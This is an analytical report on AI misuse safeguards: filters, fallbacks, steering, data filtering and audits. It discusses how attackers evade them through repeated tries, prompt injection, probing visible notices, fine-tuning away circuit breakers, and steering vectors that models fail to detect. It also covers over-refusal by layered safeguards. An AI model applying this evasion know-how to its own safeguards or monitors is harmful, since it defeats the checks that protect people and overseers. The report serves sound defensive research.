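The last system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is weak evidence for ranking it above the others. At the first system's rate, that many attempts would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate. This supports reading both sides of a conversation together,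 although the rounds of testing also differed in the model being guarded and partly in their questions and rewards.

In an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts, nobody found a jailbreak that got the final system to answer all eight questions. Nobody found one for the two-classifier cascade during its bug bounty either, but experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools.

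Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in computing relative to the compute-heavy exchange classifier. Relative to the first generation, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic says the final system needs roughly 1 percent of the computing used to run Claude Opus 4, and that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87 percent, from 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper to 0.05 percent. In the newer comparison, the rebuilt first-generation system refused only 0.073 percent of traffic, so the improvement was about a third. The probe greatly reduced the cascade's computing, but the version with the probe had a slightly higher refusal rate than the two-classifier version.

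The probe's score also counts toward the final decision. When the probe passes a conversation on to the classifier, the software combines their scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. This helps because the two tend to make different mistakes, so an attack that gets past one is less likely to get past the other. Used alone, however, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did.

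### Handing flagged requests to a weaker model

Anthropic applied filters to whole subjects in Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Its classifiers cover cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When one flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05 percent above, because one session can contain many requests. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the system could also be set to refuse flagged requests.

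Selected organizations can use the same underlying model, with some of the filters lifted, as Claude Mythos 5. Ordinary users get the stronger model for most work and the weaker one for subjects where the stronger one might help an attacker. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, as one would expect if the filter caught nearly everything, but those tests didn't include attempts to evade the filter. In a separate bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test.

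Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions, accepting that many would be harmless, so that it could release the model before it had a precise biology filter. Harmful and useful work in biology can look alike. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a better filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

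Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic also faced an outcry over limits on requests about developing advanced AI, which it had applied without notifying users and agreed to make visible (Willison, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, 2026).

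On August 7, Anthropic announced a new biology filter that cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests. Staff had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable 5 could now explain lab results and symptoms, teach biology and help clinicians with more of their work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

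Anthropic says that the new filter distinguishes harmless from ambiguous questions more finely, so the company did more than raise the threshold. It also says that the filter still generally fires on harmful and ambiguous research, but gives no hit rate from before or after the change. The 85 percent reduction covers all biology fallbacks, including those on virology and toxicology that Anthropic intended to keep, so it doesn't measure the drop in false alarms alone.

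Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Axios reported 85 percent fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. The 85 percent figure probably refers to the August change rather than a further cut, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says its biology safeguards are the same as Fable 5's.

The cybersecurity filter did change, and it lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, where the technique is more useful to attackers. The filter interrupted far less defensive coding than Fable 5's had at launch, though still more than Opus 5's. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin than on Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks. In the company's own coverage test, the filter flagged essentially all harmful examples.

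Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) describes continued strong safeguards in security and biology, and expanded programs through which security and biomedical organizations can apply for the less restricted version. Three weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, even though the delay would also affect people who would never ask about biology.

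### What a false alarm costs

How much a false alarm hurts the user depends on what happens after the filter fires. A refusal leaves the user with nothing, while a fallback to a weaker model loses only the difference in value between the two models' answers. Suppose the weaker model's answer is worth 90 percent as much as the stronger one's. A fallback filter that wrongly fires on 5 percent of harmless requests then loses as much value for users as a refusal filter that wrongly fires on 0.5 percent. In this example, fallback makes c in the earlier cost formula ten times smaller, so a developer can use a lower threshold or a broader scope.

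The average hides large differences between users, however. Someone who asks what a blood test means may hardly notice the change of model. A researcher with a protein-design problem that only the stronger model can solve is barely better off than if the request had been refused. Such researchers are also the most likely to trigger a biology filter, so averaging the value of the weaker model's answers over all requests would understate the filter's harm to users.

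Fallback also protects less than refusal when the filter is right, because the weaker model may still help an attacker. Fallback works best if the weaker model is good enough for ordinary users but lacks the dangerous ability. A developer who switches to a stronger fallback model has to check this again. Anthropic judged that Opus 5, the fallback for biology by August, couldn't help a malicious user as much as Fable 5 could.

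Another option is to rewrite the answer to omit only the hazardous details. If a user asks how a toxin works and how to purify it, the model could explain how it works and leave out the purification. If the alarm was false, the user may still get most of a good answer from the stronger model. But the omitted detail may be the one the user needs, such as the number when a nurse asks which dose of a drug is dangerous. Leaving it out without notice could be worse than refusing, because a refusal would at least send the nurse to another source.

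| After the filter fires | Cost of a false alarm | What a real attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The whole answer | Nothing from that request |
| Fallback | The difference between the two models | Whatever the weaker model provides |
| Rewritten safe answer | The omitted details, which the user may not notice | The remaining details, which may add up over several requests |

Rewriting also requires more precise judgment than refusing or using a fallback, because the system has to find the risky parts and remove them without making the rest misleading. To trigger a refusal or a fallback, a classifier only has to recognize that a conversation is risky.

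Developers could combine this with the always-on method at the start of this section. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, as future work, feeding a classifier's signals into the process that picks each token. One way would be to set α in the DExperts formula to zero for ordinary text and raise it with the classifier's score. Most answers would then keep their original probabilities and fluency, and the model could move away from a hazardous detail without ending the answer. Developers would still need a way to stop the answer when making the detail less likely isn't enough.

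## How well each kind holds up when people try to get around it

People who want a model's old behavior back can defeat a correction at four points. The gate may miss a request it should catch. The correction may act but be too weak to change the answer. Someone who runs the model may remove the component that makes the correction, or someone may retrain the model until it relearns what it had lost. A good result at one point is weak evidence that the correction will hold at the others. The bug bounties on Anthropic's filters, for example, mainly tested whether the gate missed anything.

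| Family | Gate misses the request | Correction is too weak | Someone removes the component | Someone retrains the lost ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering on every input | No gate | Yes | Yes | Nothing was lost |
| Gated steering and clamping | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing was lost |
| Edits and unlearning in the weights | Yes, if the effect depends on the input | Yes | No separate component | Yes |
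| Edits and unlearning behind a gate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing was lost |
| Token probabilities adjusted at every step | No gate | Yes | Yes | Nothing was lost |
| Filters on prompts and answers | Yes | Only with a fallback or a rewritten answer | Yes | Nothing was lost |
| Hazardous text left out of training | Only while sorting the training text | Yes, if the prompt supplies the facts | No separate component | Yes |

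People can remove a component or retrain a model only if they control the weights or the surrounding code. A company that keeps both on its own servers therefore mainly has to worry about missed requests and weak corrections, unless it lets customers fine-tune the model.

### Steering that weakened a model's refusals

A correction can also damage a safeguard it wasn't meant to affect. Models trained to refuse harmful requests often refuse harmless ones too, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) tested whether steering could reduce these needless refusals without making models less safe. It tested five steering methods on four chat models, with 256 training examples for each method and no gate. Four methods added a vector, and the fifth used directional ablation.

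To protect genuine refusals, the researchers trained the added vectors partly on harmful requests paired with refusals. For the ablation, they also removed part of the overlap between the ablated direction and the direction for genuine refusal.

They then tested the model's general ability and its responses to harmful requests, both plain and combined with known jailbreaks. The jailbreak test paired each of 25 jailbreaks with 100 requests, for 2,500 prompts. In the table, the first figure is for the unsteered model and the range covers the five methods. All figures are percentages, and the safety scores come from a classifier that rates how harmful an answer is.

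| Model | Answers to harmless requests that sound harmful | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 88–94 | 97 → 87–98 | 55 → 25–36 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84 → 88–94 | 88 → 85–93 | 60 → 42–55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 84–100 | 95 → 87–96 | 92 → 77–84 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 72–81 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44–50 |

Safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. Safety on plain harmful requests fell significantly in only four, by 7 to 10 points. General ability fell significantly in only one, on Qwen, where the MMLU score dropped from 62 to 33 percent. A developer who ran only the usual tests would have approved most of these corrections. For example, the difference-of-averages method on Llama 3.1 8B lowered safety on plain harmful requests from 97 to 93 percent, and safety under jailbreaks from 55 to 27 percent.

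Goyal and Daumé looked for the reason in Qwen's activations. In a two-dimensional projection, harmful requests with a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. Suppose a model refuses whenever an activation is above 0 on some line, and that plain harmful requests sit at 5 and those with a jailbreak at 1. A vector that shifts everything by −2 moves the plain requests to 3, where the model still refuses, and the jailbreak requests to −1, where it doesn't. Tests that use only exam questions and plain harmful requests can't detect this, because neither lies near the boundary. The projection leaves out most of what the activations contain, so it supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

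A gate might not help, because it would have to distinguish harmless requests that sound harmful from harmful requests that sound harmless, and these look alike inside the model. Ablation, where the size of the correction already depends on the input, did somewhat better than the difference of averages on every model but still lost 9 to 25 points.

The same thing happened in a second experiment, which did not involve refusals. The researchers steered models to favor a document in the prompt over what they had learned in training. Accuracy barely changed when the prompt contained no document. When it contained an irrelevant document on a related topic, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 46 percent to between 21 and 25 percent.

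None of these models had more than 8 billion parameters, but *OPIUM* (2026) cites other studies in which harmless-looking steering, including steering with SAE latents and personas, weakened safety. Steering toward refusal strengthens it. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that its method stopped over 90 percent of jailbreaks on average.

### Leaving hazardous text out of the training data

A developer can also try to leave little for a jailbreak to bring out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.4 percent of documents in the main phase of training. A gentler version used a small classifier in the final phase to restore harmless documents that the list had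 flagged. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1 percent of the training compute.

The researchers then fine-tuned the finished models on papers about the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as versions of circuit breakers, the best defenses added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly disabled the circuit breakers but didn't change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. A company that adapted a model with circuit breakers to its own documents might therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

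O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of general ability on tests of common sense, reading, and knowledge outside biology. These tests might miss some damage, since the filter also discarded a lot of harmless text. The models were weaker than other open models of their size, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered version reached 50 percent on WMDP's biology questions.

Filtering fails when the prompt contains the information that was filtered out. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. Given the abstract, the filtered models did well, because the rest of their training had taught them to read scientific text and answer questions about it. Models with circuit breakers mostly resisted, because a circuit breaker reacts to the subject wherever the information comes from. A person who already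 has the document can read it without a model, so this weakness matters more for a model that can search the web by itself.

Filtering training data also seems to work better for removing facts than tendencies. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text and sometimes got models that were easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for toxicity or a willingness to comply, which require no such knowledge.

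### When anyone can download the weights

Once a developer has published the weights, users can run the model without a separate gate, but they have to undo a change made to the weights themselves. How well such a change holds up therefore depends on how much work it takes to undo, and RMU takes little. The developer also can't patch or recall copies that people have already downloaded.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that even 10,000 steps is not much work. Anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more. The researchers expect good training material to be the bigger obstacle, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. It is unknown how much that would slow down a real attacker.

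Later work has extended and challenged this result. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models, up to 1.8 billion parameters. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering and repeatedly trained a model to predict medical text badly while it was still learning everything else. At 1 billion parameters, bringing this model up to the level of an unfiltered one took over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as it did after filtering alone. But in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found that the *Deep Ignorance* model could lose its advantage in a short fine-tuning test, so leaving out the data doesn't guarantee slow relearning.

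### What repeated tries do to a hit rate

The cost comparison earlier in this report assumed a hit rate of 95 percent, but a user whose request fails can try again. If the tries are independent and the gate has a hit rate of t on each, the chance that it catches all n of them is

tⁿ

If t is 95 percent, the gate has about a 60 percent chance of catching all of ten tries and a 0.6 percent chance of catching all of a hundred. To have a 95 percent chance of catching all ten, it would need to catch each one 99.5 percent of the time. If we use 60 percent in the comparison of the two kinds of correction and keep the other values the same, the always-on correction becomes the better choice once H exceeds about 2,750 times c, instead of 22,000 times c. Repeated tries can also get past an always-on correction that has only made the behavior less likely.

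Success rates are hard to compare unless researchers report the number of tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives the example of an attack that works on 1 percent of tries and so has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that grading errors add up in the same way, so a long series of tries can produce a "success" that is only a grading mistake.

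Real tries are not independent, partly because some requests are much harder to get answered than others, and repeating a hard one achieves little. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks of this kind on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one try, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. If the tries had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38 and 99 percent. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the chance of every try failing shrinks exponentially for any single request, but the average of that chance over many requests falls far more slowly because of the hardest ones.

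Resistance to attack also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, attackers had succeeded 78.6 percent of the time by the 200th attempt, or 57.1 percent with additional safeguards.

People also learn from their tries, so an estimate that treats each try as independent is too optimistic. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) studied players who attacked one another's prompt defenses. Within a week of receiving a successful attack, players reused it against someone else 10.0 percent of the time, compared with 0.72 percent for a failed one. One success can make many later tries more likely to succeed, including those by other people.

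A company that hosts the model can limit how many tries a user gets. If it closes an account at the third flag, and each try has a 95 percent chance of being flagged, a user has only a 14 percent chance (1 − 0.95³) of getting anything through first, again assuming independent tries. But counting flags alone would punish heavy users. At a false alarm rate of 0.5 percent, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests would collect five flags on average. The company therefore has to consider how serious the flags are and how close together they come.

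Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe such a system for a hypothetical developer. It logs flagged requests, suspends and then bans accounts, and checks identities so that banned users can't easily return. The researchers measure its value in time:

p_after(r/Q + E(r)) = p_before(r/Q)

Here r is the number of harmful requests that the model answers, Q is the number a user would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the number of days spent evading the safeguards. The function p_before gives the user's chance of causing the harm after a given time without safeguards, and p_after gives that chance with them. If 100 answers would normally take 10 days and evasion adds 60, the user needs 70 days to reach the same chance of success, and many people would give up before then. To estimate E(r), the developer adds the time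 testers would have lost to each ban instead of banning them.

This approach works poorly when a few answers are enough to cause the harm. It also requires a gate, because an always-on correction creates no flags to count, and a hosted model, because nobody can close the account of a person running a downloaded one.

### Layers that fail together

Developers can combine always-on and conditional corrections in the hope that one stops attacks that the other misses. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this with using vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infections. O'Brien and colleagues found that data filtering withstood fine-tuning but not information in the prompt, while circuit breakers withstood information in the prompt but not fine-tuning. Models with both defenses resisted a wider range of attacks than models with either alone, but no defense held when the researchers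 combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt.

The benefit depends on whether the layers fail on the same inputs, a concern that *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises for safety methods in general. If two layers let through shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each layer lets through 10 percent, both together let through 1 percent when ρ is 0 and 5.5 percent when ρ is 0.5. The second layer still helps in the correlated case, but it roughly halves the failures instead of cutting them by nine tenths.

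*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) attacked seven safeguards separately and compared which of 100 harmful requests got past each. The strongest, a guard model, reduced the success rate from 74 to 3 percent, while the other six left it between 65 and 75 percent. Among those six, the correlations between pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two separate attacks on a model with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62, so much of the overlap came from some requests being easier to get answered than others. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the safeguards share a flaw, but it also gives no reason to treat their failures as independent.

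Layers from different companies may still fail together. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) found correlated errors between language models used to approve an AI agent's actions, even though the models in each pair came from different vendors.

False alarms also add up across layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full set of safeguards refused 83 percent of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60 percent they had predicted from the separate layers. Another layer is therefore most likely to be worth adding if it fails at a different one of the four points from the existing layers. A second text classifier can miss the same disguised request as the first, and anyone who downloads the model can leave out both. A request that gets past the classifier yields much less if the model never learned the hazardous facts and the user can't supply them.

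## Who can tell that a correction was applied

A company can ban an attacker or repair a weak layer only if it knows when its corrections were applied and when they weren't. Users want to know whether a poor answer is the best the model can do. An outside auditor wants to know whether the company applies the corrections it has described, and no others. Always-on and conditional corrections leave different evidence for each of these parties.

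### Logs and comparisons

Software can log a gate's decision on each request, along with the time, the gate's score, the subject and what the correction did next. A graded gate, such as the one in DSAS, gives a value for every token. A developer can use these records to find which customers a filter interrupts most often. The developer can tell from a log entry that the gate fired, but not that the answer changed, because the model might have refused anyway. If the software writes an entry only when the gate fires, there is no record of the requests the gate missed.

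A change to the weights applies to every prompt, so there is no separate decision to log. After unlearning with RMU, for example, no record shows which answers the change altered. The developer can still run the old and new weights on any prompt and compare the results. With a steering vector, the developer can make the same comparison by rerunning the prompt at strength zero. This measures how the correction changed the answer, while a log of a conditional correction only shows when it was applied.

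| Correction | What the developer has | What a user sees | What an outside auditor can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the weights | No record per request, but two versions to compare | Nothing, unless answers change noticeably | Any input, given both versions |
| Vector or instruction on every input | A known setting and the option of rerunning without it | Often odd answers on unrelated subjects | A sample of ordinary requests |
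| Gate with a hidden action | A log of firings | A different answer with no explanation | Little, without the log or a good guess at the subject |
| Gate with a refusal or a notice | A log of firings | The refusal or notice | How often the gate fires on chosen requests |

An auditor who receives only the weights of a hosted model can miss a correction, because the gate and the steering vector may be in the surrounding code. With a downloaded model, anyone can compare the published versions to see which weights changed, but the comparison doesn't show what the change is for.

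### Fable 5's hidden safeguards

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, included a conditional correction that users were not supposed to notice. It applied to requests about developing frontier language models, such as building pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure or specialized AI chips. The system card said that Fable 5 would keep answering these requests, but that Anthropic would limit its effectiveness through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", which trains a small addition to the weights. Anthropic's other new filters visibly switched to an older model instead.

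Anthropic has since removed this passage from the card, but Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) quotes it at length. The company estimated that the measures would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. It expected little other change in the model's behavior, according to a further passage in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anyone who read the card knew that the correction existed, but nobody outside the company could tell whether it had been applied to a particular request.

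Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. A technical limit would also affect people willing to ignore the terms.

By June 11, after protests from researchers, Anthropic had apologized and promised to make the correction visible. It explained its original choice in a statement quoted in The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026): "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Making them robust takes time, while invisible safeguards could target less and cause very few false alarms, so the company could release the model sooner. It warned that the visible version would cause more false alarms until its classifiers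 improved.

The argument about probing is sound but incomplete. An attacker can use a notice to learn which wordings the gate catches, then change one phrase at a time until the notice disappears. To withstand this, the gate must also fire on requests that only resemble the forbidden ones, many of which are harmless. If the correction is silent, the attacker doesn't know whether a new wording got past the gate or the model is bad at the task.

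Critics objected mainly to how hiding the restriction affects everyone else. Willison disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals, and found the worry about self-improving AI "pretty science-fiction". The News International reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis called the practice "secret sabotage". Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction, even if some were commercial, but in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* he described hiding it as a serious mistake, which the company fixed within 48 hours.

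The critics' strongest argument concerns the harm done by each false alarm. An engineer who gets a notice can ask another model, but one who unknowingly gets slightly worse training code may spend days looking for the fault. In the earlier formula, hiding the correction lowers the false alarm rate f but raises the harm per false alarm c, so it helps only if f falls by a larger factor than c rises. Anthropic published no estimate of c. Users also couldn't check the claim that false alarms were few, because they couldn't report ones they couldn't see.

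### What changed when the safeguard became visible

The changelog in Anthropic's revised card, dated June 11, records that flagged requests now trigger a fallback to an Opus model. In the Claude apps, a notice tells the user which model received the request. By default, the Messages API blocks the request and returns a reason and a category that developers' programs can read. If developers turn on automatic fallback, the response shows when a fallback has happened.

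Testers can count how often a visible correction is applied. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks in a command line, Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent and Mythos 5, the version with some filters lifted, scored 88.0 percent. Anthropic could report that 20.9 percent of Fable 5's trials had hit a safety refusal and continued with Opus 4.8. If the correction had been hidden, an outsider running the same test would have seen a lower score and probably concluded that the model was weaker.

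Outsiders can also estimate the false alarm rate of a visible gate. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes one method, which sends the model harmless exam questions from MMLU, counts how many the classifier blocks, and uses Opus 4.8 as a control. It warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier on its servers without changing the model, so each measurement describes only the moment it was taken. An audit of a set of weights, by contrast, stays valid for as long as people use those weights.

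The revised card still includes information about the hidden version that only the developer could have collected. Early prototypes changed the model's capabilities while it ran and caused repeated reasoning failures, which Anthropic likened to "answer thrashing" in an earlier model. Anthropic tracked the model's apparent distress using external signs and internal probes, and reports that the launched version did not increase it. A user who saw one of these reasoning failures would have had no reason to suspect that a safeguard had caused it.

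### How many requests it takes to find a correction

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated posts on X, including some about baseball and the renaming of a streaming service, with remarks about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. The new instruction behind these remarks accompanied every request, and users noticed it within hours. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorization, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts and to monitor the bot around the clock.

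This suggests that rare conditional corrections are harder for outsiders to find. If a correction affects a share q of requests, the chance that n random requests include at least one affected request is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 0.03 percent, a tester needs about 10,000 random requests for a 95 percent chance of including one that triggers the correction. A single request is enough if the correction visibly changes every answer.

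A tester would need far more than 10,000 requests to detect a hidden correction, because the tester also has to recognize the affected answer. Suppose the correction lowers the model's success rate from 80 to 60 percent on the requests it affects. The success rate over all traffic then falls by only 0.006 percentage points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this drop with a standard statistical test, a tester would need about 700 million random requests with the correction and as many without it.

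A correction that rarely fires is hard to detect with random requests, but much easier to detect for a tester who guesses its subject. If every request concerns pretraining pipelines and the gate fires on all of them, about 80 requests with the correction and 80 without it would reveal the same drop. The tester would still need access to a version without the correction, which the company may not offer.

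The correction may also affect much more than 0.03 percent of the traffic from the organizations it applies to. If those organizations made up 0.1 percent of the total and sent average amounts of traffic, the correction would affect about 30 percent of their traffic. If they sent ten times the average, it would affect about 3 percent. Those customers would have had many affected answers to examine, but no unaffected ones on the same subject.

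Some always-on corrections are also harder to notice than Grok's, because detection depends as much on how visibly each answer changes as on how many answers change. For example, a correction that lowers the success rate from 80 to 79 percent on every request would take about 26,000 requests per version to detect.

### Traffic that never reached the gate

The developer can also be wrong about where a gate is running. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that between May 2025 and April 2026, its classifiers for biological weapons had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges in that time. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations.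 Outside vendors had vetted them, but many vendors could not have screened out even a malicious person with basic technical training.

The classifiers caught none of these exchanges on the contractor platforms because the exchanges never reached them. This was a failure of coverage, so improving the classifiers would not have helped. The overall hit rate is the share of in-scope requests that reach the gate multiplied by the gate's hit rate on those requests. If 90 percent of in-scope requests reach a gate and it catches 95 percent of those, it catches 85.5 percent overall.

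The cause was a flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so nobody could find the problem from the logs. An empty log looks the same whether all the requests were harmless or the gate was off. A developer can tell the two apart by logging every check, including those where the gate stays closed, and comparing the number of checks with the number of requests. Sending a known harmful test request through every route would also work. Someone might even have noticed the gap from the missing alarms. Anthropic's later filter flagged 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, and at that rate 133 million exchanges would have produced about 66,500 alarms.

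Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could search them afterward. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people sent in the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from red-teaming exercises, and 62 came from neither. That last number is small, but it depends on Sonnet 5's hit rate. Constantin notes that Anthropic also conceded that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

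Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees with the company that the main worry is the likelihood of similar gaps elsewhere. He adds that someone who claims to have got around the classifiers may well have found a route without a classifier, rather than a jailbreak. Bug bounties that test only routes with classifiers can't find such gaps.

### Finding misses with a second detector

Where the gate does run, a developer can't tell from its log which harmful conversations it missed. To find some of them, the developer can run a different detector on the same traffic and have people review the conversations that only one of the two flagged. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Suppose reviewers confirm 400 harmful conversations found by the gate and 300 found by the second detector, with 240 on both lists. The gate caught 240 of the second detector's 300, or 80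 percent. If it also caught 80 percent of all harmful conversations, there were 400 / 0.8 = 500 in total. Together the detectors found 460, so both missed about 40. The number is higher if the two tend to miss the same conversations.

A second detector is only practical if it requires little extra computation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic has used since June. After each answer, software adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a sentence of explanation. The check requires little new computation because the intermediate results from processing the conversation are still in memory. The Chinese news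 site 凤凰网 reports in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026) that the extra computing is under 2 percent.

On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, at a false alarm rate of 1 percent. These figures measure agreement between the two methods, so harmful conversations that both missed don't lower the 78 percent.

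A false alarm rate of 1 percent would be high for a filter that refuses requests, but a false alarm here takes up a reviewer's time and doesn't change the user's answer. According to 凤凰网, the system also groups flags by organization each day and sends accounts with repeated serious flags to the safety team, so reviewers don't have to read every flagged conversation.

Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. 凤凰网 describes one case in which a single API customer accounted for more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US center for missing and exploited children. The developer can use such cases to retrain the gate that missed them.

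The assessment is hidden from the user and left out of the later conversation, for a reason similar to Anthropic's original argument for Fable 5's hidden safeguards. In a test reported by 凤凰网, using self-assessment to block attacks as they happened lowered attackers' success rate only from 79 to 54 percent, because attackers could see what triggered the blocking and try something else. Hiding the assessment is easier to defend than hiding Fable 5's safeguards, because the assessment only records an observation and doesn't change the answer. Users still can't see or contest what it records about them.

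If Claude assesses its own answers, a disguise that gets Claude to help with a harmful request may also get Claude to describe the request as harmless. A separate classifier is less likely to make the same mistake, so self-assessment is better used alongside one than in place of one.

### Whether models can detect steering

A user who suspects hidden steering might ask the model about it. To test whether a model could answer, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, added vectors for concepts such as "London" to the activations of seven open models and asked whether anything had been injected, and if so, what. Without special training, the models reported an injection in at most 8.1 percent of cases. The researchers also cite earlier tests on Claude models in which detection was unreliable.

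They then fine-tuned the models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5 percent of the injections and named the right concept in 71.2 percent of cases. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3 percent. None of the models reported an injection when there was none.

The researchers' mathematical model suggests how detectable a vector should be:

detectability = α · √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

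Here α is the steering strength, v is the vector and Σ describes how activations vary across ordinary prompts. Steering is easier to detect when it is strong, or when it is in a direction in which ordinary activations hardly vary. In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate was near zero at strengths below 1 and exceeded 90 percent at a strength of 2.

But the trained models had learned to recognize a family of directions rather than steering in general. All the training vectors were differences of averages. When the researchers instead computed vectors for the same purpose from the main direction of variation, a method like Lee and colleagues', Gemma detected 1 percent of them. A developer who computes the vector differently could therefore avoid detection, even without knowing that the model had this training.

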